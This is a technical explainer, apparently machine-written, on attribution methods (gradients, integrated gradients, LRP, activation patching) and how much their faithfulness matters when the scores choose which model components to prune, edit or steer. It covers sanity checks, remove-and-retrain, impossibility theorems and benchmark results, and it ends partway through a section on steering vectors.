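# Does the faithfulness of an attribution matter when it is used to steer, edit or prune a model?

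## How attribution scores came to choose what to change in a model

An attribution method scores the inputs or internal parts of a neural network by how much each one contributes to an output. Researchers built the early methods to explain predictions to people. For a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", for example, the method gives every pixel a score. Over the following decade, researchers applied the same calculations to the network's internal parts, and engineers started using the scores to choose which parts to delete, rewrite or adjust. A score is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. An explanation plainly needs to be faithful, but it is less obvious how much faithfulness matters when the score is only used to choose what to change.

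Attribution moved from scoring a model's inputs to scoring its internal parts. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted their method to language and stopped the calculation before it reached the input, because the aim was to score the model's attention heads. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the internal version component attribution. They argue that it shares its techniques with the input version, and they treat model editing as a downstream task of attribution. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, list three separate workflows that use attribution scores: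 pruning, safety editing, and the search for circuits, which are small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding layer converts each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

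A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in information from the current position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block contains thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's prediction of the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

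Because the blocks add their outputs to the stream, the contribution of each part is a separate term in a sum. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the attention step, leaving out the MLP and normalisation, as

$$r^{l+1} = r^l + \sum_h W^l_h\, o^l_h$$

where $r^l$ is the residual stream before layer $l$, $o^l_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W^l_h$ projects that output back into the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the matching term for a single MLP neuron, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by one row of the block's output matrix. A researcher can delete any such term, or replace it, and let the rest of the model run.

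A component is any internal part of a model that one can score and change, such as a weight, a row of a weight matrix, a neuron, a head or a whole layer. The number of components depends heavily on which unit is chosen. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which have 2 to 4 billion parameters, contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Eswar and colleagues work with rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one output dimension of a linear layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these rows.

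One further kind of component does not exist in the model until somebody trains it. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f_j(x)$, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

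$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$, together with its strength $f_j(x)$, is an SAE feature. Researchers can score a feature as they would a neuron, and change it by scaling its strength or adding more of its direction to the stream. The reconstruction is only approximate, so a feature is part of a description of the model rather than part of its weights.

### The scores

Let $F$ be a number read off the model's output, such as the logit of the correct token, and let $a_i$ be the activation of component $i$. The cheapest gradient score is **gradient times activation**:

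$$\phi_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

Gradient times activation estimates how much of $F$ would disappear if the activation went to zero, assuming $F$ changes linearly. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that covers the version for inputs, points out that the gradient is close to zero where $F$ is locally flat, even if a larger change to the same quantity would alter the output substantially.

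**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by choosing a baseline $a'$ and averaging the gradient over the whole line from the baseline to the actual value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(a' + t(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,dt$$

The scores then add up exactly to $F(a) - F(a')$. They depend on the baseline, for which the 2017 paper suggests a black image or a zero embedding. In practice, programs approximate the integral in a small number of steps (Eswar and colleagues use 16), and each step requires another backward pass.

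**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output value and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In its basic form,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

so that each neuron receives a share of the relevance $R_j$ of every neuron it feeds, in proportion to what it contributed there. The total stays constant: in every layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions of the neurons sum to the prediction logit. Most implementations adjust the rule to keep the denominator away from zero. LRP looks quite unlike a gradient method, but Sarpong and Commey record a case where the two coincide. In a network that has only ReLU units and no bias terms, one common variant of LRP gives the same numbers as gradient times input. Transformers do not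 meet those conditions, so there the choice between the two can matter.

All of the scores above are calculations about a model that nobody has touched. **Activation patching** is an experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The last run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with the activation of one component overwritten by its stored clean value. If the answer moves from Rome back towards Paris, the component matters for the answer. With $\mathrm{LD}$ for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the score is

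$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the effect, and 1 means it restored all of it. Researchers also call the technique causal tracing, and under that name it guided ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a model's weights.

The trouble is cost, since patching takes a separate run for each component on each prompt. **Attribution patching** replaces all those runs with a linear estimate:

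$$\hat\Delta_i = (a_i' - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i'$ is the component's activation on the other prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component in the model, according to *AtP* (2024). If one sets $a_i'$ to zero the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so the two scores are close relatives and share a weakness. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

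$$\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms}, \qquad \delta = a_i' - a_i$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $F$. The estimate is good when the output responds to the patch in nearly a straight line, and it can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign when the response curves. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders, describes the usual repair, which is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does.

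**Direct logit attribution** uses the additive structure of the residual stream. It takes the vector $c_i$ that a component adds to the stream and computes its dot product with the unembedding vector $u_t$ of a token $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i(t) = c_i\cdot u_t$$

Direct logit attribution measures how far a component directly pushes the model towards a given token, leaving out whatever later layers do with the component's output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small transformers that predict a property of elliptic curves, uses it alongside activation patching. Patching identified the positions that determine the prediction. Direct logit attribution then showed that the second layer's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much as the first layer's and 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head, so the study next examined the neurons in that MLP.

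Some simple baselines, by contrast, do not use $F$. For row $i$ of a weight matrix $W$ with output $h_i$, **weight magnitude** is the average of $|W_{ij}|$ over the row and needs no data. **Mean activation** is the average of $|h_i|$ over a sample of text. Wanda, a popular pruning score, combines the two ideas; Eswar and colleagues adapt it to rows as $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$, where $\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical size of input $j$. A large weight or a highly active neuron may not matter to the behaviour in question, but these baselines take little compute, so an attribution method that cannot beat them is hard to justify.

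### From a score to an intervention

Methods that use scores to change a model all follow much the same procedure. An engineer scores the model's components, sorts them by score, intervenes on the top or bottom $k$, and measures what the model then does. The score used for sorting is called the selector, and it need not be an attribution.

Pruning deletes a model's lowest-scoring components by setting them to zero. Eswar and colleagues score every row on 128 short samples of Wikipedia text, rank all the model's rows together, and zero the lowest-scoring fraction, with no retraining afterwards. They then measure perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across at each step, and it rises as the model deteriorates. For the intact Llama-3.1-8B it is 10.6. They increase the fraction from zero to 90 per cent in steps of five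 percentage points, and repeat the test removing the highest-scoring rows first, which should raise perplexity quickly if the scores identify important rows well.

Editing means changing the weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, begin by collecting answers that show some attribute, such as refusing a harmful request, and answers that do not. For each block, the difference between the average outputs on the two sets gives a direction $v$. Each head and each MLP neuron then receives the score

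$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\; W_i\mu_i)$$

where $W_i$ is the component's output weights, $\mu_i$ its average input, and $v_i$ the direction for its block. The score is positive if the component usually writes along the direction and negative if it writes against it. Components with a score near zero stay as they are. Every other component gets a small weight change that strengthens or weakens its output along $v_i$, by an amount that grows with $|g_i|$. A threshold does the work of $k$ here. Sun and colleagues measure the attribute and the model's general performance together, since an edit that buys safety by wrecking the model is of little use.

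Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector, and leaves its weights unchanged. Wang and Veitch replicate a well-known case, Inference-Time Intervention, on a model with 1,024 attention heads. For each head they train a probe, a small classifier that separates truthful from untruthful answers using only that head's output, and they keep the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. During generation they add to each of these heads a vector pointing from its average activation on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones. Two judge models grade the new answers for truthfulness and for informativeness, because a model could avoid saying anything false by declining to answer. Probe accuracy is not strictly an attribution, because it measures whether a head contains information, and the rest of the model may never use that information.

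### What an intervention can establish

Eswar and colleagues separate several claims that might follow from a successful intervention. A set of components is *sufficient* if changing it produces the intended effect. It is *specific* if changing comparable components outside the set does not. The usual test of specificity is a matched random control, in which the same number of components is chosen at random from the same layers. A set is *necessary* if nobody can produce the effect without it.

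A component can be sufficient and specific without being necessary. For example, if two heads each write "Paris" into the residual stream strongly enough to determine the answer, patching either one into a corrupted run restores the answer, so each is sufficient. Most other heads would fail the same test, so each is also specific. But neither is necessary, because the other head can still produce the answer alone. Eswar and colleagues argue that pruning and safety editing require only sufficiency and specificity, and that necessity matters when someone presents the top-ranked components as *the* mechanism.

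Papers use different terms for similar measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and Subramani call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the model removed. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy a model loses when they delete the circuit instead of a random set of equal size and similar composition. This is much closer to what Eswar and colleagues mean by specificity. Li and Subramani call a circuit specific if deleting it hurts its own task more than deleting other tasks' circuits does.

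The result of an intervention also depends a good deal on its content. A fixed edit has its content set in advance, such as zeroing a row or adding a vector computed from average activations. In a fitted edit, an optimiser searches at the chosen location for the change that best produces the target behaviour. Wang and Veitch try both on the same heads. For the fitted version, they replace the average-difference vector with a small weight update, confined to the chosen heads and trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. A fixed edit can fail at a location that matters because its content was badly chosen, whereas the optimiser in a fitted edit may make up for a poor choice of location.

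Attribution methods have a long record of failure as explanations. They often disagree about the same prediction, and some return nearly the same picture after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Many of these failures may not carry over when the score is used only to select what to change. Someone pruning a model needs a list of rows that are safe to remove, and ranking the important rows in the wrong order does no harm as long as they stay off that list. But Eswar and colleagues warn that a bad selector can go unnoticed, because retraining after pruning may bring perplexity back to its target even if the rows were badly chosen.

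Researchers have also used successful edits as evidence for the explanations that suggested them. A localisation is the claim that a behaviour or fact sits in particular components. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cites ten works that checked a localisation by editing the model at the suggested place, and four more that did so with suggested directions. It objects that such a check does not show that the edit works better where the localisation is stronger, that the component was necessary, or that editing elsewhere would not have worked better. This leaves open whether getting the intended behaviour by changing the highest-scoring components confirms the attribution.

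## What tests of faithfulness measure, and which failures a selector inherits

Nobody knows how much each part of a trained network contributes, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They check whether the scores change when the model changes, whether removing the highest-scoring inputs does the most damage, or whether the scores let a user predict how the model responds to an altered input. Between 2018 and 2022, all of these tests revealed serious failures, mostly in methods that score pixels or table columns. For an engineer choosing components to prune or edit, a failure matters only if it changes which components are chosen or what the engineer does to them.

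### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image according to its score. They started from the minimal requirement that an explanation of a trained model should change if somebody destroys what the model has learned. In the parameter-randomisation check, they computed the map for an image, replaced the weights of the network's top layer with random numbers, recomputed the map, and continued down the network until every layer was random. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In the data-randomisation check, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

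The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU unit, failed the parameter check. Even when all the weights were random, its maps stayed the same, on every architecture and dataset. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the two methods, failed in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no information about the model.

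Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score had changed little. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) explains that the bird stays visible because both scores contain the input as a factor, and an image multiplied by a random vector still looks like the image.

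Gupta and Arora's remedy is to compute a map for every possible label and keep a pixel only where the chosen label has the most extreme score. With random weights and $k$ labels, each pixel is kept with a probability of about $1/k$, so the map is nearly blank and the method passes the check. Passing this way is weak evidence that the remaining scores are right.

### The dispute over the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original result depended on the choice of pictures. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in the image. An untrained network's map and the correct map of a trained network may both outline it, so the check has no difference to detect. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon,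 and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the untrained one, so it passed the check on this task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods can meet this condition that it hardly separates them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation check conflicts with another popular test, occlusion, which covers the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how quickly the prediction falls. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly on the randomisation check but beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients by a wide margin on the occlusion test. They give two reasons for the conflict.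 First, pure noise does extremely well on the randomisation check because two noise maps have nothing in common, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Second, randomising from the top leaves part of the model's behaviour in place.

They prove a version of this last point. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another group of equal size, and that the weights above are random with mean zero. The probability that the small activations overtake a positive contribution from the large ones is at most $P(Z \ge K)$, where $Z$ follows a standard Cauchy distribution. For $K = 10$ this is about 3 per cent. Strongly active channels therefore still dominate the output after randomisation, and a faithful map should still highlight them. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether the weights affect the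 map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Researchers in 2026 use the check roughly that way. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the layer-by-layer version but drops SSIM, an image-similarity measure that Binder and colleagues showed can favor noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a complementary diagnostic and reports that the map from a method called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original after the last three layers were randomized.

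*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a result that bears more directly on selection, from a medical image classifier with a built-in explanation. After full randomisation, the top 10 per cent of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A selector using the map would have picked an almost entirely different set of patches. The whole maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure of the explanation. High similarity between whole maps can therefore hide an almost complete change in the top-ranked patches, which are the only ones a selector uses.

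### Removing pixels and retraining

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) evaluates the top of an attribution's ranking. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring fraction with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the scores picked out the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. The test includes retraining because the original network was not trained on altered images, and their unfamiliarity can itself lower accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on such images still reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

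These are the accuracies on ImageNet after retraining with the top-scoring 90 per cent of pixels removed. A lower figure means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 10.41 |

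The three standard methods did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random. It adds noise to the image 15 times, computes the gradient each time, squares the results and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance instead. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, also did worse than random, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. Squaring without averaging lifted the standard methods slightly above random. Squaring has the same effect on a ranking as dropping the sign, so a strongly negative score also seems to indicate importance for the purpose of removal.

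ROAR has its own weaknesses. Accuracy may not change until every copy of some redundant information has been removed, and the retrained network differs from the one that produced the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also documents a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' lead might come from that bias, but it seems very unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

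### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can work out from a score how the model behaves near a given input. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input $x$ and the average output over a baseline $\mu$:

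$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

The user's task is to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when input $j$ moves by at most $\delta$, for example whether the output rises or falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of answering correctly in the two cases, each taken for the worst model in its class. For any rule that looks only at the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

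$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin flip already achieves.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around $x$ and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near $x$ with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

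An example with one input shows how the proof works. Take $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, so that completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. One model is $f(z) = z$. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 as $z$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope $-1$, reaching 1 at $z = 1$. Both models get a score of 1, because the score depends only on the outputs at the endpoints. But the user asked about the slope at $x = 1$, where raising the input further increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

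This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on networks trained on real data than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output depended on the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. They also prove that the gradient is always reliable for sufficiently small changes. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model about it. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would be enough to test whether ten pixels matter, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

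If the baseline is zero, deleting a component moves it all the way to the baseline, outside the neighbourhood that the theorem covers. In the one-input example, the score of 1 is exactly the output lost when the input is set to zero. Integrated gradients predicts this deletion exactly for the same reason that it is useless for predicting a small change. With several components, only the sum of the scores is guaranteed to be correct. It equals the effect of deleting all the components, but the individual scores may divide that effect badly. For steering by small amounts, the gradient is the safer guide because it measures the local effect.

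*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the correlated inputs differently. This is a serious problem for claims about which inputs matter in general, but someone pruning one particular network can give up stability across alternative networks.

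### From pixels to internal components

The theorems also apply to internal components, because one can treat a layer's activations as inputs to the layers above. The experimental results carry over less well. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and a network's components may not be as redundant. ROAR trains new networks, whereas an engineer changes an existing one. A selector also usually averages its scores over many examples, while a saliency map concerns one image. Randomised pixel maps look alike because they share the raw image as a factor. In a component score, the corresponding factor is an activation, which the weights of the lower layers have already shaped. The pixel results are good reasons to test a selector, but we cannot predict its performance from them.

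Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a direct test on language models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method ranks a model's edges, the connections between its heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark keeps the top fraction and replaces what flows along all the other edges with values from a different prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the other prompt's answer, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is

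$$\frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the intact model. Mueller and colleagues average over ten circuit sizes in two ways. One measure (CMD) is the average distance from 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The other (CPR) is the average faithfulness itself, which rewards finding components that push towards the right answer.

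Random rankings have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, where lower is better. On tasks like completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", attribution patching of edges scores between 0.01 and 0.15 across four models. Using integrated gradients between the two prompts lowers the range to 0.01 to 0.04. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that an LRP-style rule also ranks edges well. Integrated gradients did worse than random at selecting pixels in ROAR, so that failure does not transfer to every selection task. This is likely because the benchmark used here measures the effect of replacing one activation with another, which is what the score estimates. On the harder set of school science questions, however, attribution patching of whole heads and blocks scored 0.69 against 0.74 for random, partly because including a block counts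 as including all of its edges.

Exact patching, which measures the true effect of each edge, was not always the best selector. On the Mary-and-John task it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 (lower is better) but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where the faster estimate scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples, which may explain some of the gap. Exact patching also changes one edge at a time, they point out, while the benchmark changes thousands together, so accurate scores for single edges can still lead to a poor set.

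*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking for selection. At each training step, the method draws a random $k$, partly replaces the activations of the components outside the current top $k$, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. It leads the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues explain that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the method, because adding a constant to every score leaves a learned ordering unchanged, so the scores need not add up to anything. The method also follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to optimise the task directly.

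The intact model has a faithfulness of 1, so an average of 5.6 is possible only if the selected circuits produce a much larger logit difference than the intact model does. Arora and colleagues call this a flaw in CPR, and add that the measure gives most of its weight to large circuits. Components that exaggerate a behaviour are useful to somebody who wants to strengthen it, but they are an inaccurate account of what the model computes, so the better selector here is not necessarily the more faithful description.

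### Attribution errors, from least to most harmful

How much an error matters to selection depends on what the engineer does with the scores. In rough order of harm:

1. Wrong scale. Doubling every score, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the top $k$ unchanged.

2. Wrong order within the selected set, or within the rejected set. At a fixed $k$ this also changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such a figure covers the whole ranking, and two methods could disagree that much and still share most of their top $k$. The order starts to matter if the strength of the edit follows the score, as it does in Steer2Edit.

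3. Random error on individual examples. Averaging over many examples reduces it. Averaging does nothing about an error that points the same way every time, and for that reason a ranking that stays stable across samples is a poor proxy for a correct one. It can also do harm: a head that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half gets an average near zero.

4. Wrong sign. This is mostly harmless if the engineer ranks by absolute value and sets the chosen components to zero, and squaring the scores even helped in ROAR. If the sign decides whether to strengthen or weaken a component, an error pushes the model the wrong way. Zhang and Wang offer a warning signal for attribution patching, the ratio $|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta| / (2|\hat\Delta|)$ of the leading error term to the estimate. When it is near 1, the true effect may have the opposite sign. They traced most of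 the error to the response of the later layers. The curvature at the component itself had almost no correlation with it (0.04), so one cannot spot a bad score by looking at the component alone.

5. Missed interactions. If two components back each other up, each may score zero even though removing both destroys the behaviour. Averaging over examples does not help when the backup is always present.

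6. Scores that do not depend on the weights. Such a selector has no information about what this model learned, so whatever success it has must come from elsewhere.

### How a score that ignores the weights can still select well

Components in some layers matter far more to a given behaviour than components in others. Suppose a model has two layers of 100 units, and 30 units in the lower layer affect the behaviour but only 2 in the upper one. If a score ranks all lower-layer units first, but in random order within each layer, selecting from the top of the ranking finds a relevant unit 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for random choice across the whole model. The score looks almost twice as good as chance, even though it contains no information about individual units. A matched random control, which draws its units from the same layer, also succeeds 30 per cent of the time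 and so removes the apparent advantage. Pruning researchers check for the same problem by shuffling scores within layers.

Activation size can have a similar effect. Binder and colleagues argue that strongly active channels tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them are. A score that mainly follows activation would hardly change when those weights are randomised, so it would fail the check of Adebayo and colleagues. It could still find components whose deletion changes the output a lot, but it would be much less useful for finding components specific to one behaviour, because a channel that is active on every prompt gets a high score on all of them.

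*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation idea to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It finds that several common quality measures do not always separate a trained transformer from a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with random baselines on a causal editing test. The trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.73. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true ones. Features can therefore do well on an editing test even if they reflect little of what the model has learned.

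### A worked example with two redundant units

Suppose the strength of a behaviour is $f = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two units, and a third unit $c$ has no effect. On the current prompt all three activations are 1, so $f = 1$, and either $a$ or $b$ alone would give the same value.

The gradient is zero for every unit. The sum $a + b$ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either unit does nothing. Deleting one unit has no effect either, because $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero follows the line on which all the activations equal $t$. There $f = \min(1, 2t)$, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 until $t = \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards:

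$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^{1/2} 1\,dt = \tfrac12$$

The score for $b$ is the same, and the two add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $a = b = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting one unit at $a = b = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raising one unit from $a = b = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To switch the behaviour off, an engineer has to delete both $a$ and $b$, which gives $f = 0$. Integrated gradients ranks those two highest. The gradient and single deletions leave three units tied, so choosing two of them at random finds the right pair only one time in three.

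Suppose we want to prune two units and keep the behaviour. Selecting by integrated gradients removes $c$ and then one of the others, and $f$ stays at 1. Selecting by single deletions removes both $a$ and $b$ one time in three. Rescoring after each removal prevents this, because once $a$ is gone, the new score for $b$ reflects that deleting it takes $f$ from 1 to 0. Hooker and colleagues recommend the same recalculation for decision rules of the form "A or D".

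Raising either unit to 1 is enough to switch the behaviour on from a prompt where $a = b = 0$. The gradient at that prompt is 1 for both units and correctly identifies them, whereas the gradient at the prompt where the behaviour is already present is zero for both and misses them. Zero is still the right answer for a slight nudge on that second prompt, because the nudge would have no effect.

Switching either unit on or off alone has an effect of 0 or 1, depending on the starting point, so the integrated-gradients score of 0.5 is always wrong as a prediction of a single intervention. It still works as a selector for switching off, pruning and switching on. The score also doesn't determine the mechanism. The function $f = (a + b)/2$ gives each unit the same score of 0.5, but here neither unit can stand in for the other, so the same pruning of $c$ and one other unit would reduce the behaviour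 to half strength.

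## Why successful control need not show that the attribution was right

Suppose an engineer changes the ten attention heads with the highest attribution scores for a model's refusals, and the model then refuses less often. This success supports the attribution only to the extent that a wrong attribution would have led to a worse result. If changing ten badly chosen heads would have worked almost as well, the engineer has learned almost nothing about where refusal comes from.

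Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we initially give the attribution a 0.30 probability of being right. If right attributions pass the test 95 per cent of the time and wrong ones 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.06, and a success raises the probability only to 0.31. If wrong attributions pass 10 per cent of the time instead, the ratio is 9.5, and a success raises the probability to 0.80. The table also shows the effect of a failure and includes a test that right attributions often fail. All the numbers are illustrative.

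| Passes if right | Passes if wrong | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Several properties of neural networks let an intervention succeed even when it targets the wrong place or direction. Other properties make a test fail even though the attribution is right.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

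When an engineer adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a small strength $\alpha$, to the activation at one layer, the output logits change by approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\,J(x)\,v$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation on prompt $x$. If $J(x)$ maps some other vector $v_0$ to zero, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same first-order effect, and so does $v+\beta v_0$ for any number $\beta$. From this Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable. Infinitely many vectors produce the same outputs, so the outputs cannot reveal which one, if any, is the model's own direction for a trait such as formality.

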